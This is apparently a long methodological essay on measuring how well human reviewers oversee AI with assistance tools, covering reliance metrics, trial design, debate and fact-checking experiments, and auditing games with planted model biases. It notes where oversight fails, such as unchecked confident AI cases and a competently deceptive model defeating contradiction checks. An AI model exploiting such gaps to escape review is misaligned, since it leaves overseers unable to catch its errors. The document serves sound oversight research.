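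Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice and another afterwards. They looked only at cases where the first judgement and the advice disagreed, because someone who already agreed with the advice can't be shown to have relied on it. When there are two possible answers, these cases have four possible outcomes. The counts given for these outcomes are invented.

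| First judgement | Tool | Takes the tool's answer | Keeps her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 (correct reliance) | 20 (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 6 (overreliance) | 24 (correct self-reliance) |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the top row in which she rightly switches, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the bottom row in which she rightly refuses:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{30}{30+20}=60\%,\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{24}{24+6}=80\%.$$

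Neither RSR nor RAIR is very informative without the other. A reviewer who never switches has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. If she switches at random in 30% of disagreements, her RSR is 70% and her RAIR is 30%. In a two-way choice, the two measures add up to 100% if she switches equally often for right and wrong advice, and to more than 100% if she switches more often when the advice is right.

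That check changes the interpretation of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, who asked 200 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants received AI advice either alone or with the influential words highlighted. Without highlighting, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These add up to 101.5%, so participants adopted correct advice barely more often than incorrect advice. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but it mostly reflects reluctance to switch at all.

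With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9% (p = 0.05) and RSR fell to 69.5% (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues argue that people can't simply have followed the advice more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. I don't think the data can support that conclusion, because their test result is compatible with a fall in RSR of about 10 points.

In larger datasets, people are somewhat better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but they still often stick to their own answer when the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as detecting skin cancer and fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

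A single score for "appropriate reliance" may not show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a person who always follows it relies appropriately in 80% of cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, there was no evidence that explanations increased people's willingness to follow advice more when it was right than when it was wrong (p = 0.387).

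To calculate these measures, researchers need the correct answer for each case, the output the reviewer saw, and her judgement before and after she saw it. Timestamps should confirm the order. A control group without the tool has no advice to accept or refuse, so RAIR and RSR can compare two versions of a tool but not a tool with no tool. Asking the control group to judge each case twice is still useful, because people sometimes correct themselves on a second look, and researchers would otherwise attribute those corrections to the advice.

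Asking reviewers for a first judgement, before they see the tool's output, may also change the behaviour the trial is trying to measure. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which having to decide before seeing the advice reduced overreliance. People might also defend an answer once they have given it, which would increase underreliance. A reviewer who knows that help is coming may put little effort into her first answer, which would then understate how well she performs without the tool. If the tool's output will be on the screen from the start in ordinary use, a trial that asks for first judgements tests a different procedure.

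One solution is to ask reviewers for first judgements on a random selection of cases, then compare their final decisions on those cases with their final decisions on the rest. Another is to skip first judgements and use the control group. On cases where the tool is wrong, the control group's accuracy minus the tool group's is the net damage. This difference can't identify which decisions were overreliance, and it understates overreliance if the tool's wrong output sometimes prompts a reviewer to find the right answer.

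### From noticing a fault to fixing it

A fault does no less harm because a reviewer noticed it. She has to report it, someone has to accept the report, and someone has to make a fix that works. Continuing the invented trial, the 100 faulty cases might fare like this:

| Faulty cases that are | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 66 | 83 |
| Reported | 60 | 75 |
| Accepted by the developers | 48 | 48 |
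| Fixed | 40 | 40 |

The gain disappears when the reports reach the developers. Without the tool, 60 of the 150 reports (40%) are correct, compared with 75 of 273 (27%) with it. Developers who keep receiving false alarms may start dismissing reports. Here they accept 80% of the correct reports from unassisted reviewers but only 64% of those from assisted ones, which is 48 reports in each case. Better reports, such as ones that include a failing test, might have prevented this.

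The developers had time to fix only 40 faults, so if they had accepted more reports, the rest would have joined a queue. The tool could still help if it led them to fix serious faults instead of trivial ones, which is a reason to weight this outcome by severity too. Gains can also be lost earlier, when reviewers notice a fault but don't report it because the form is tedious or they fear looking foolish. Researchers can ask reviewers to list doubts they decided not to report, although asking may prompt some reports.

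At every step the denominator should be all 100 faulty cases, not just the faults reviewers reported, because the tool influences which faults they report. If it helps them find subtle faults that developers are slow to believe, the acceptance rate among reported faults will look poor even when developers treat each fault just as they would have without the tool.

### When the truth is known for only some cases

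In real work, nobody plants the faults, and an organisation often learns whether a case was faulty only if a reviewer reported it. It can investigate the reports to find out how many were right, but the cases that reviewers passed go unexamined unless something breaks, so most misses go undetected. If the hit rate counted only the faults that were discovered, a reviewer who reported one obvious fault and passed everything else would score near 100%.

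The remedy is to have experts check a random sample of the cases that reviewers did not report. Suppose reviewers report 150 of 1,000 cases and 60 of those prove faulty. Experts then check 85 of the other 850 and find four faults. Each sampled case stands for ten, so the estimate is 40 missed faults and a hit rate of 60%. In general, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat m=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

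where $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ is faulty and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the researchers chose to sample it.

An estimate based on only four faults is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty cases among the unreported ones runs from about 1.3% to 11.6%, so the hit rate could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 85%. Sampling risky-looking cases more heavily makes the estimate more precise, as long as every unreported case has some chance of selection and the weights reflect those chances. The experts should not know which group a case came from. If the organisation instead waits for faults to surface, both groups need the same length of follow-up.

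### Choosing outcomes in advance

A trial could report a dozen outcomes, and some will probably favour the tool by luck. If the tool affects none of ten independent outcomes and the significance threshold is 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends that researchers name one primary outcome before they begin, or one composite whose weights they justify. If they later change it, they should report both the original and the new analysis.

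The primary outcome should match the decision the trial informs. For an early test of whether critiques contain useful information, $d'$ is a good choice because it doesn't rise when reviewers merely become more suspicious. An organisation deciding whether to buy the tool cares more about severity-weighted loss or, in a field trial, the severity-weighted share of faults that get fixed. *READY or Not* instead fixes a reliability target and looks for the way to meet it with the least reviewer effort. In its clinical example, two AI systems with almost identical accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%) needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to reach the 76% target. A trial could likewise use reviewer effort as the primary outcome once detection is good enough.

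A tool can improve the primary outcome and still do unacceptable harm elsewhere. Researchers should set a limit for each important harm, such as a rise of no more than five percentage points in the false-alarm rate, and accept the tool only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Finding no statistically significant harm is not enough, because a small trial will find few significant harms even if the tool is harmful. For example, if the estimated rise is two points and the interval runs from −2 to 6, the rise is not significant, but the trial has not shown that the harm is tolerable because the interval extends above five.

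When several outcomes could each support a claim that the tool works, the significance threshold has to be stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of outcomes. Holm's method is less conservative. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With four p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but the first two are under Holm. No correction is necessary if the tool has to pass every test, for example by raising hits and also keeping false alarms within the limit, because one lucky result isn't enough to support the claim.

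Preregistration means publishing these decisions, with a date, before collecting data. The plan should also cover details that look minor. Jain and colleagues, for example, analysed only the first 28 sentences that each rater judged, and counted ratings of "Disputed" and "Unsupported" as "Inaccurate". Both choices are reasonable, but so are the alternatives, and a researcher who chose after seeing the results could pick whichever made the tool look better. The plan for an oversight trial should also define when a reviewer's comment matches a planted fault, and how to treat reports of real faults that nobody planted.

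### The 33 guidelines and the threshold of 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines* covers every stage of a trial. Much of it is standard good practice from medicine and the social sciences, such as checking that graders agree, keeping the scoring rules fixed, and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals. It recommends that researchers list possible harms in advance, including overreliance and loss of skill, measure them identically in both groups, and report all of them, significant or not. Other items cover stopping rules, shared data and code, and conflicts of interest, particularly when the company that makes the tool supports the study.

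The guidelines also call for analyses under alternative assumptions. They cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% came close to the original estimate. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them all improves trials of AI, and that some teams will struggle to do so.

The most contentious item is a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines* takes the figure from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues, and allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. It also recommends reporting exact p-values and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" rather than sorting results into significant and non-significant, which is slightly at odds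 with setting a threshold.

The argument for a strict significance threshold is that early studies set precedents in a young field. Suppose one in ten of the tools tested works, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Out of 1,000 trials, 80 would give true positives. At a threshold of 0.05, another 45 would give false positives, which is 36% of all positive results. At 0.005, only four or five would, or about 5%.

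That calculation assumes that the trials keep their 80% chance of detection, which takes about 70% more participants. *Principles and Guidelines* accepts that the stricter threshold needs larger samples, but skilled reviewers are scarce and expensive. If the sample stays the same size, the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 50%, so about half of the tools that work appear to fail. Significant results also overstate the true effect more, by about 29% on average in this example compared with 12% at the usual threshold, because only estimates inflated by chance reach the stricter threshold.

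A strict threshold also doesn't fix a badly chosen control group or unrealistic cases, and applying it to harms is dangerous because researchers would then dismiss a harm with a p-value of 0.02. The right threshold depends on the decision. A team that can switch off a cheap tool next week risks little by trying one on modest evidence, while a company that plans to cut its number of reviewers because of a tool should want much stronger evidence. I would keep 0.005 for general claims that a kind of tool improves oversight, and let an organisation making its own choice weigh the estimated effect and its confidence interval against the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

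## What have experiments with assisted reviewers found?

Most experiments with assisted reviewers have used fact-checking or exam-style questions, because researchers can establish the right answers. Assistance has often made people more accurate than they were alone. But assisted people have rarely been more accurate than the AI itself, except on cases where the AI was unsure. Some of the larger gains also shrink under a stricter comparison.

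### Early tests of critiques and debates

According to Jain and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's 2024 study, OpenAI's code critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

Other early experiments tested debate, in which two debaters, usually AI systems, argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and did little otherwise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. Judges scored higher than this with debate.

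In ordinary use, however, an AI argues for whichever answer it rates as more likely. This arrangement, called open consultancy, is much harder to outperform because a judge who always agrees with the AI is right as often as the AI is. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) knew of no public test in which another method had outperformed it with human judges and a modern frontier model.

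They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model had outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that many participants used their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve.

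*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' beliefs before and after a debate. On questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = 0.028). On related subtopics, it rose from 50.56% to 58.43% (p = 1.0). The paper presents this second rise as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value gives no evidence of transfer. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the debate from the effect of thinking about the question twice.

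### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report the largest set of results on different forms of assistance. They measured their AI fact-checker's confidence as the share of its repeated runs that agreed on a verdict. Confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and unassisted raters, voting by majority, were right on 71.3% (p = 0.006), so leaving these sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

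The researchers then asked whether assistance could make the raters better still on those doubtful sentences. They collected ratings in four waves, and raters came to use different versions of the tool in different ways:

| Wave | Raters | Sentences | How raters came to be in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | All 1,918 | One group, no assistance |
| Second | About 72 in each of ten groups | 611 with confidence up to 0.75 | Each group had its own slice of the rater pool |
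| Follow-up | 264 | The same 611 | One group, with evidence, open to earlier participants |
| Third | About 471 in each of four groups | All 1,918 | Open to the whole pool, and raters could join several groups |

The second wave comes closest to a randomised trial. It had ten groups, nine with different forms of assistance and one with none. Each rater belonged to only one group, and the researchers spread people from the first wave evenly across the groups. But Jain and colleagues don't say that they assigned raters to groups at random. If they assigned people by sign-up order, for example, the groups could have differed in skill from the start. The third wave is weaker because raters could choose which groups to join and could carry habits from one to another. Comparisons between waves are not randomised.

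In the second wave, unassisted raters were right on 67.3% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and raters who saw search results and selected quotations were right on 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other form of assistance gave a significant improvement. The evidence for a benefit is fairly weak, because the study compared nine forms of assistance with the baseline, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0056. One chart in the paper gives the unassisted figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% agrees with the paper's separate results for sentences that the AI got right and wrong.

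Evidence came out ahead because the AI was wrong on so many of these sentences. The results for three of the groups show how:

| What raters saw | AI right (60.5% of sentences) | AI wrong (39.5%) | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

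The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and does not appear in the paper. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts lost about 16 points when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of their gain when it was right. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could still help a rater when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score had much less to check than raters with evidence. They did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong (p = 0.042), even though the confidence score was low in those cases. Their overall accuracy was also lower than that of raters with evidence (p = 0.043). Time may explain part of the difference, because raters with evidence spent much longer on each sentence than unassisted raters did, and no group had extra time without the tool.

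The ranking would probably change on easier sentences. If the rates in the table stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would beat quotations wherever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Some forms of assistance beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone was even more accurate on those sentences, so having people check them lowered accuracy.

The study's best-known figure is 91.3%, the accuracy of the AI combined with raters who had evidence. The paper reports a highly significant difference (p = 0.001) between this and the 89.3% for the AI combined with unassisted raters. But the 89.3% comes from the first wave and the 91.3% from the follow-up, which was open to people who had practised in earlier waves. In the third wave, which had both kinds of raters at the same time, the combination scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it, a gain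 of 0.2 points rather than 2.

By then, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the doubtful sentences, evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and raters who saw the AI's entire output, including its confidence, did worse than unassisted raters (70.0% against 74.1%, p = 0.004). Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. This is plausible, because raters who have learned to find good sources need less help finding them but can still be misled by a wrong verdict. However, less able raters may also have dropped out between waves, and it isn't possible to separate the two explanations with these data.

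Paying raters for accuracy did not change the results much. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. With the bonus, raters who saw evidence had a 3.5-point advantage over unassisted raters, which was no longer significant (p = 0.348), though the assisted groups did the task a week after the unassisted group.

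The sentences came from Gemini in late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. A current model would have low confidence in its ratings of different sentences, probably harder ones, and people might no longer rate those more accurately than the model does.

### Does checking an answer reveal that it is wrong?

In practice, reviewers usually know the AI's answer before they start checking it. Recchia and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments to test how well people judge an AI's answers when they know it is usually right. The questions had two options each and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. The AI was right 75% of the time in both experiments.

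In the first experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions, once before and once after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to read an AI-written argument for each option before chatting. Accuracy across both groups rose from 55% to 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%), which was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI. No control group answered twice without a chatbot, but second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain a rise as large as 16 points.

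Reading both arguments made participants less inclined to follow the AI. Chatting typically multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about three if they had seen the arguments, and by about five if they had not. Participants who saw the arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), but this result was exploratory, and there was no significant benefit overall (p = 0.43). In the preregistered test, the arguments did not significantly help people distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (p = 0.48). The arguments may simply have made people more cautious.

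In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

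The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, gave each 48 questions over several weeks, and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. A randomly assigned half also saw a list of AI-written research questions, such as what a particular Lojban word means, meant to help them check the answer.

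The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). The reported spread of scores implies a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −3 to +1 points, which rules out the 8-point improvement the researchers had designed the experiment to detect. A better list might still help, since experts judged that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful.

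Participants stated their confidence after reading the AI's answer and again after searching online. On average, the search made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues, who named their paper after this result, interpret it as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. A participant who found support for one of the AI's claims may have taken it as support for the AI's conclusion.

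But both groups saw the AI's answer, so random assignment doesn't help to explain why their confidence rose. The questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which a web search misleads people, whatever they believed beforehand. Researchers could test for confirmation bias by randomly hiding the AI's answer from some participants until they have finished their research.

The closest thing to such a comparison is a separate group of ten people who worked without AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but the researchers did not randomly assign them, and with so few people the true average could plausibly be between about 64% and 82%. Their scores varied far more than those of participants who saw only the AI's answer, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4. The two best scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The scores of people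 who saw the AI's answers clustered around the AI's own 75%, as they would if most of these people ended up adopting its answers.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

In the experiments on confirmation bias, people followed the AI too readily when it was wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people also follow it too little when it is probably right. They asked participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave a probability that each statement was true, with no reasons or sources. Participants could look things up, and they earned more for accurate answers.

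In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used the results to estimate how often people are right at each level of AI confidence. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have achieved by following the AI. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

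This suggests a simple division of labour, with the AI deciding the confident cases and people deciding the rest. The researchers predicted how accurate that policy and several others would be, then tested them on about 2,000 new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order, so the comparison between policies is properly randomised. The results, with the AI alone added for comparison, were:

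| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide, with one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

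Showing people the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points (p < 0.001), but they remained less accurate than the AI. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and people the rest, was more accurate than having either decide everything. Under that division, also showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points (p = 0.44), though the data are consistent with a benefit of up to about 0.7 points. The standard errors for the five tested policies are between 0.1 and 0.4 points. Dividing the work also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting statements the AI decided as zero.

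People's excessive trust in themselves explains their failure to follow a confident AI better than distrust of the AI does. Of the statements that participants in the first stage called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues also modelled how people combined their own information with the AI's, and found that people gave the AI's information roughly the right weight and their own too much. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and it rests on several assumptions, including that everyone combines information in the same way.

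Each participant worked under all five policies, so habits from one could have affected the next, but the conclusions were the same when the researchers analysed only the results from each person's first policy. A more serious limitation is that participants learned the right answer after every statement, which reviewers at work rarely do. About 65% of the statements were true, so a person who answered "true" every time would have scored only about 4 points below the unassisted participants. When the researchers checked 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with the official answer on three and found too little evidence to judge another three.

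### Auditors and agents' logs

None of these participants was a professional auditor examining a model or reading an agent's log. Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no randomised study of expert auditors using log-inspection tools or interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model. Such studies may exist elsewhere. The published evidence on auditing tools comes mostly from experiments in which the auditor is an AI.

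*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls such experiments auditing games. In theirs, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to improve the AI agent's results. The agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its replies, not with interpretability tools. Tools that do well alone might also fail to help human auditors, but humans might use them quite differently.

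In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent looks for biases that researchers planted in medical models. The agent always has the model's ordinary responses, but must use two of its limited number of turns to request an interpretability tool's output. The experiment therefore tests what the tool adds to methods that any auditor would already have. This arrangement would carry over well to trials with people.

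Studies that test such tools with people are small or don't measure how well people oversee AI. The user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents an interpretability tool, collected only subjective ratings after short sessions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closer to a test of log inspection. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether an AI agent had correctly completed tasks on a computer, with about five minutes per task. The researchers chose tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, and varied the order of the interfaces so that practice wouldn't favour any of them. But an experiment with 12 people can reliably detect only very large differences between interfaces.

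### Where the results agree and conflict

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and helps to explain when people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, there were losses in decision tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, it tended to do worse than the AI alone. The average loss was no longer clear in studies from 2022 and 2023. These patterns come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain them.

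The experiments with reviewers follow the same pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking sentences on which the AI was unsure | 67.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Checking statements based on Wikipedia | 68.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Specialist questions, with a chatbot | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Specialist questions, with online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |

The first row uses the raters who saw evidence. "People alone" means participants' first guesses in the third row and the ten non-randomised people in the fourth. The first row is the only one where people did better than the AI, and the only one where the combination beat both.

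The experiments looked at different cases and showed people different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether people follow AI too much or too little. Jain and colleagues found the most harmful deference where the AI was unsure and gave reasons for a wrong verdict. Agarwal and colleagues found too little deference where the AI was confident and gave only a number. The same reviewer could easily make both mistakes, and a trial that reports only the reviewer's average accuracy would miss them.

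Results conflict on whether seeing arguments for both answers helps. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who saw both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw two opposing outputs did no better than unassisted raters, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. The raters shown both outputs had twice as much text to read as any other group, so many may have ignored it, and they couldn't question the AI afterwards. Neither experiment found a significant improvement in overall accuracy.

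Material to help people check for themselves also had mixed results. Quotations helped DeepMind's raters, at least until they had practised, but a list of research questions did not help the freelancers. The raters were given quotations and so didn't have to find sources, while the freelancers still had to search for their own, and many of the questions on their list led them in unhelpful directions.

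The most consistent finding is that dividing cases between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence works better than having either judge all of them. When people had no assistance, this division was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone in the DeepMind study and 1.4 points more accurate in the economists' experiment. The second result is more reliable because the economists chose their confidence thresholds in one stage and tested them in another, whereas DeepMind's researchers chose theirs using the same data on which they reported results.

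As a method of oversight, though, this division has a serious weakness, because nobody checks the cases on which the AI is confident. In the DeepMind study, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences it would have decided by itself. An organisation that divides work this way should therefore still have people check a random sample of the confident cases, or it won't be able to tell if those errors become more common.

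## What can reviewers' attitudes tell us?

Reviewers' attitudes to a tool matter to an organisation because reviewers who distrust it may never open it, and those who feel that a decision belongs to someone else may keep their doubts to themselves. But people can like a tool that makes them worse at their work, and in several experiments they badly misjudged how AI had affected them.

### Which attitude to measure

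Each question about reviewers' attitudes should name the system it is about. A programmer who uses a critique tool to review code from an AI agent is dealing with two systems, so "Do you trust the system?" is a poor question. If the tool shows her that the agent makes many mistakes, she should trust the tool more and the agent less.

AI can make people more confident in their own judgement while making them less accurate. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, they chose that option far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

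Felt responsibility is how accountable a reviewer feels for the outcome. Workload is how demanding she finds the reviewing. Willingness to object is whether she would delay a release, or raise a doubt with someone senior, when she can't prove she is right. A tool could improve one of these and worsen another. For example, it could make the work easier but leave her feeling less responsible because the tool now seems to be in charge.

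Researchers can pair each attitude with something the reviewer does:

| Attitude | A question to ask | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool | How far can you rely on the critiques to find serious faults? | How often she overrides the tool, and what she would give up to keep it |
| Trust in the AI under review | Of 100 changes by this agent, how many contain a serious fault? | How many changes she approves without running a test |
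| Confidence in her own judgement | How likely is it that your decision is right? | Whether she asks for a second review |
| Felt responsibility | If this change causes a failure, how far will that be your fault? | Whether she follows up a doubt outside her assigned files |
| Workload | How mentally demanding was the task? | How many more cases she accepts at a fixed rate of pay |
| Willingness to object | Would you delay a release over a doubt you couldn't prove? | Whether she escalates a planted fault close to a deadline |

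### How a tool can make the AI look safer than it is

A reviewer may come to think a coding agent safer simply because she has a tool for checking it. Suppose 10% of the agent's changes are faulty, and the tool flags 30% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. When the tool flags nothing, the chance that the change is faulty is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.70}{0.10\times0.70+0.90\times0.95}\approx7.6\%.$$

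The lack of a flag should therefore lower her estimate only from 10% to 7.6%. If she takes it to mean that a change has no faults, she will approve faulty changes more confidently than before.

Researchers can detect this by asking reviewers to estimate what share of the cases they approved are faulty, then comparing the estimates with the true share. In the invented trial of 1,000 cases used earlier, unassisted reviewers approved 850 cases, of which 40 were faulty (4.7%). Reviewers with the critique tool approved 727, of which 25 were faulty (3.4%). Suppose the unassisted reviewers guess 5%, which is about right, and the assisted ones guess 1%. The tool has made the approved code slightly safer, but it has also made reviewers much too optimistic about that code. Researchers who only asked reviewers to rate their trust from 1 to 7 would see that trust had risen but couldn't tell that it was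 now too high.

People who never see the tool can make the same mistake. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. They may assume that the person can explain the AI's decision or change it, even when the person can do neither. A manager who hears that reviewers have an advanced auditing tool could make a similar assumption, so asking managers for the same estimate would be useful.

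### Questionnaires for workload and trust

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. One item is "How hurried or rushed was the pace of the task?" In the original version, they also go through all 15 pairs of these factors and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a factor is its weight:

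$$\text{workload}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{6}w_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the rating of factor $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

The scoring method can change the result. Suppose a reviewer gives 80 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 60 for time pressure, 40 for performance, 70 for effort and 45 for frustration. Her simple average is 50. If her weights are 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1, her weighted score is about 66, because physical demand no longer lowers it. Researchers should choose one method in advance and also report the six ratings separately.

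People who expect high numbers to mean success can misread the performance item, because its scale runs from "perfect" at the low end to "failure" at the high end. The index also can't distinguish wasted effort from useful effort. Mental demand might fall because a tool finds the relevant documentation, or because reviewers have stopped thinking about the code.

Many researchers measure trust with the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five of the statements express distrust, so researchers usually subtract those answers from 8 before averaging all 12.

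Averaging the trust and distrust items together can hide a useful combination of attitudes. A reviewer who gives 6 for "reliable" and 6 for "wary" averages 4 on those two items once "wary" is reverse-scored, the same as someone who gives 4 for both because she has no opinion. But the first reviewer may have the right attitude to a good but imperfect tool. Reporting trust and distrust separately helps with this problem. The scale also includes "I am familiar with the system", and agreement with that item will rise with use whether or not the tool deserves more trust.

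To measure willingness to object, researchers can borrow from Edmondson's 1999 scale of psychological safety, the shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks. One of its seven items is "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues." This item describes the team, so a reviewer might agree with it and still stay quiet herself. Validating any of these scales usually means checking that its items correlate with one another and with related measures. It doesn't establish that a higher score predicts better fault-finding.

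### What behaviour adds

People don't always act on the preferences they state. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants judged, with advice from AI models, whether patients had heart disease and whether a home team had won. They generally preferred a model whose input data had been chosen by experts and an algorithm together. When they had to use the advice, they relied on that model no more than on the others.

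Researchers can measure how much reviewers value a tool by asking them to put a price on it, provided the answer has real consequences. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, the researcher asks a reviewer for the smallest bonus she would accept to do the next session without the tool. Suppose she says £12. A computer then draws a random offer between £0 and £30. If the offer is at least £12, she gets the amount offered and works without the tool; otherwise she keeps the tool and gets no bonus. She has no reason to exaggerate, because her answer doesn't affect the size of the offer, and asking for too much could only make her miss an offer she would have liked. Researchers should use this method after measuring the main outcomes, since it determines who works without the tool next.

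But the price measures what the tool is worth to her, and the tool she values most may be one that lets her approve code without reading it. Other behaviour is just as easy to misread. Overriding the tool may reflect distrust or, if the tool was wrong, good judgement. Asking for a second review may be a sign of care or a way to pass on responsibility. If each reviewer can ask for a second review only five times, researchers can at least see whether she does so for the cases she is most likely to get wrong.

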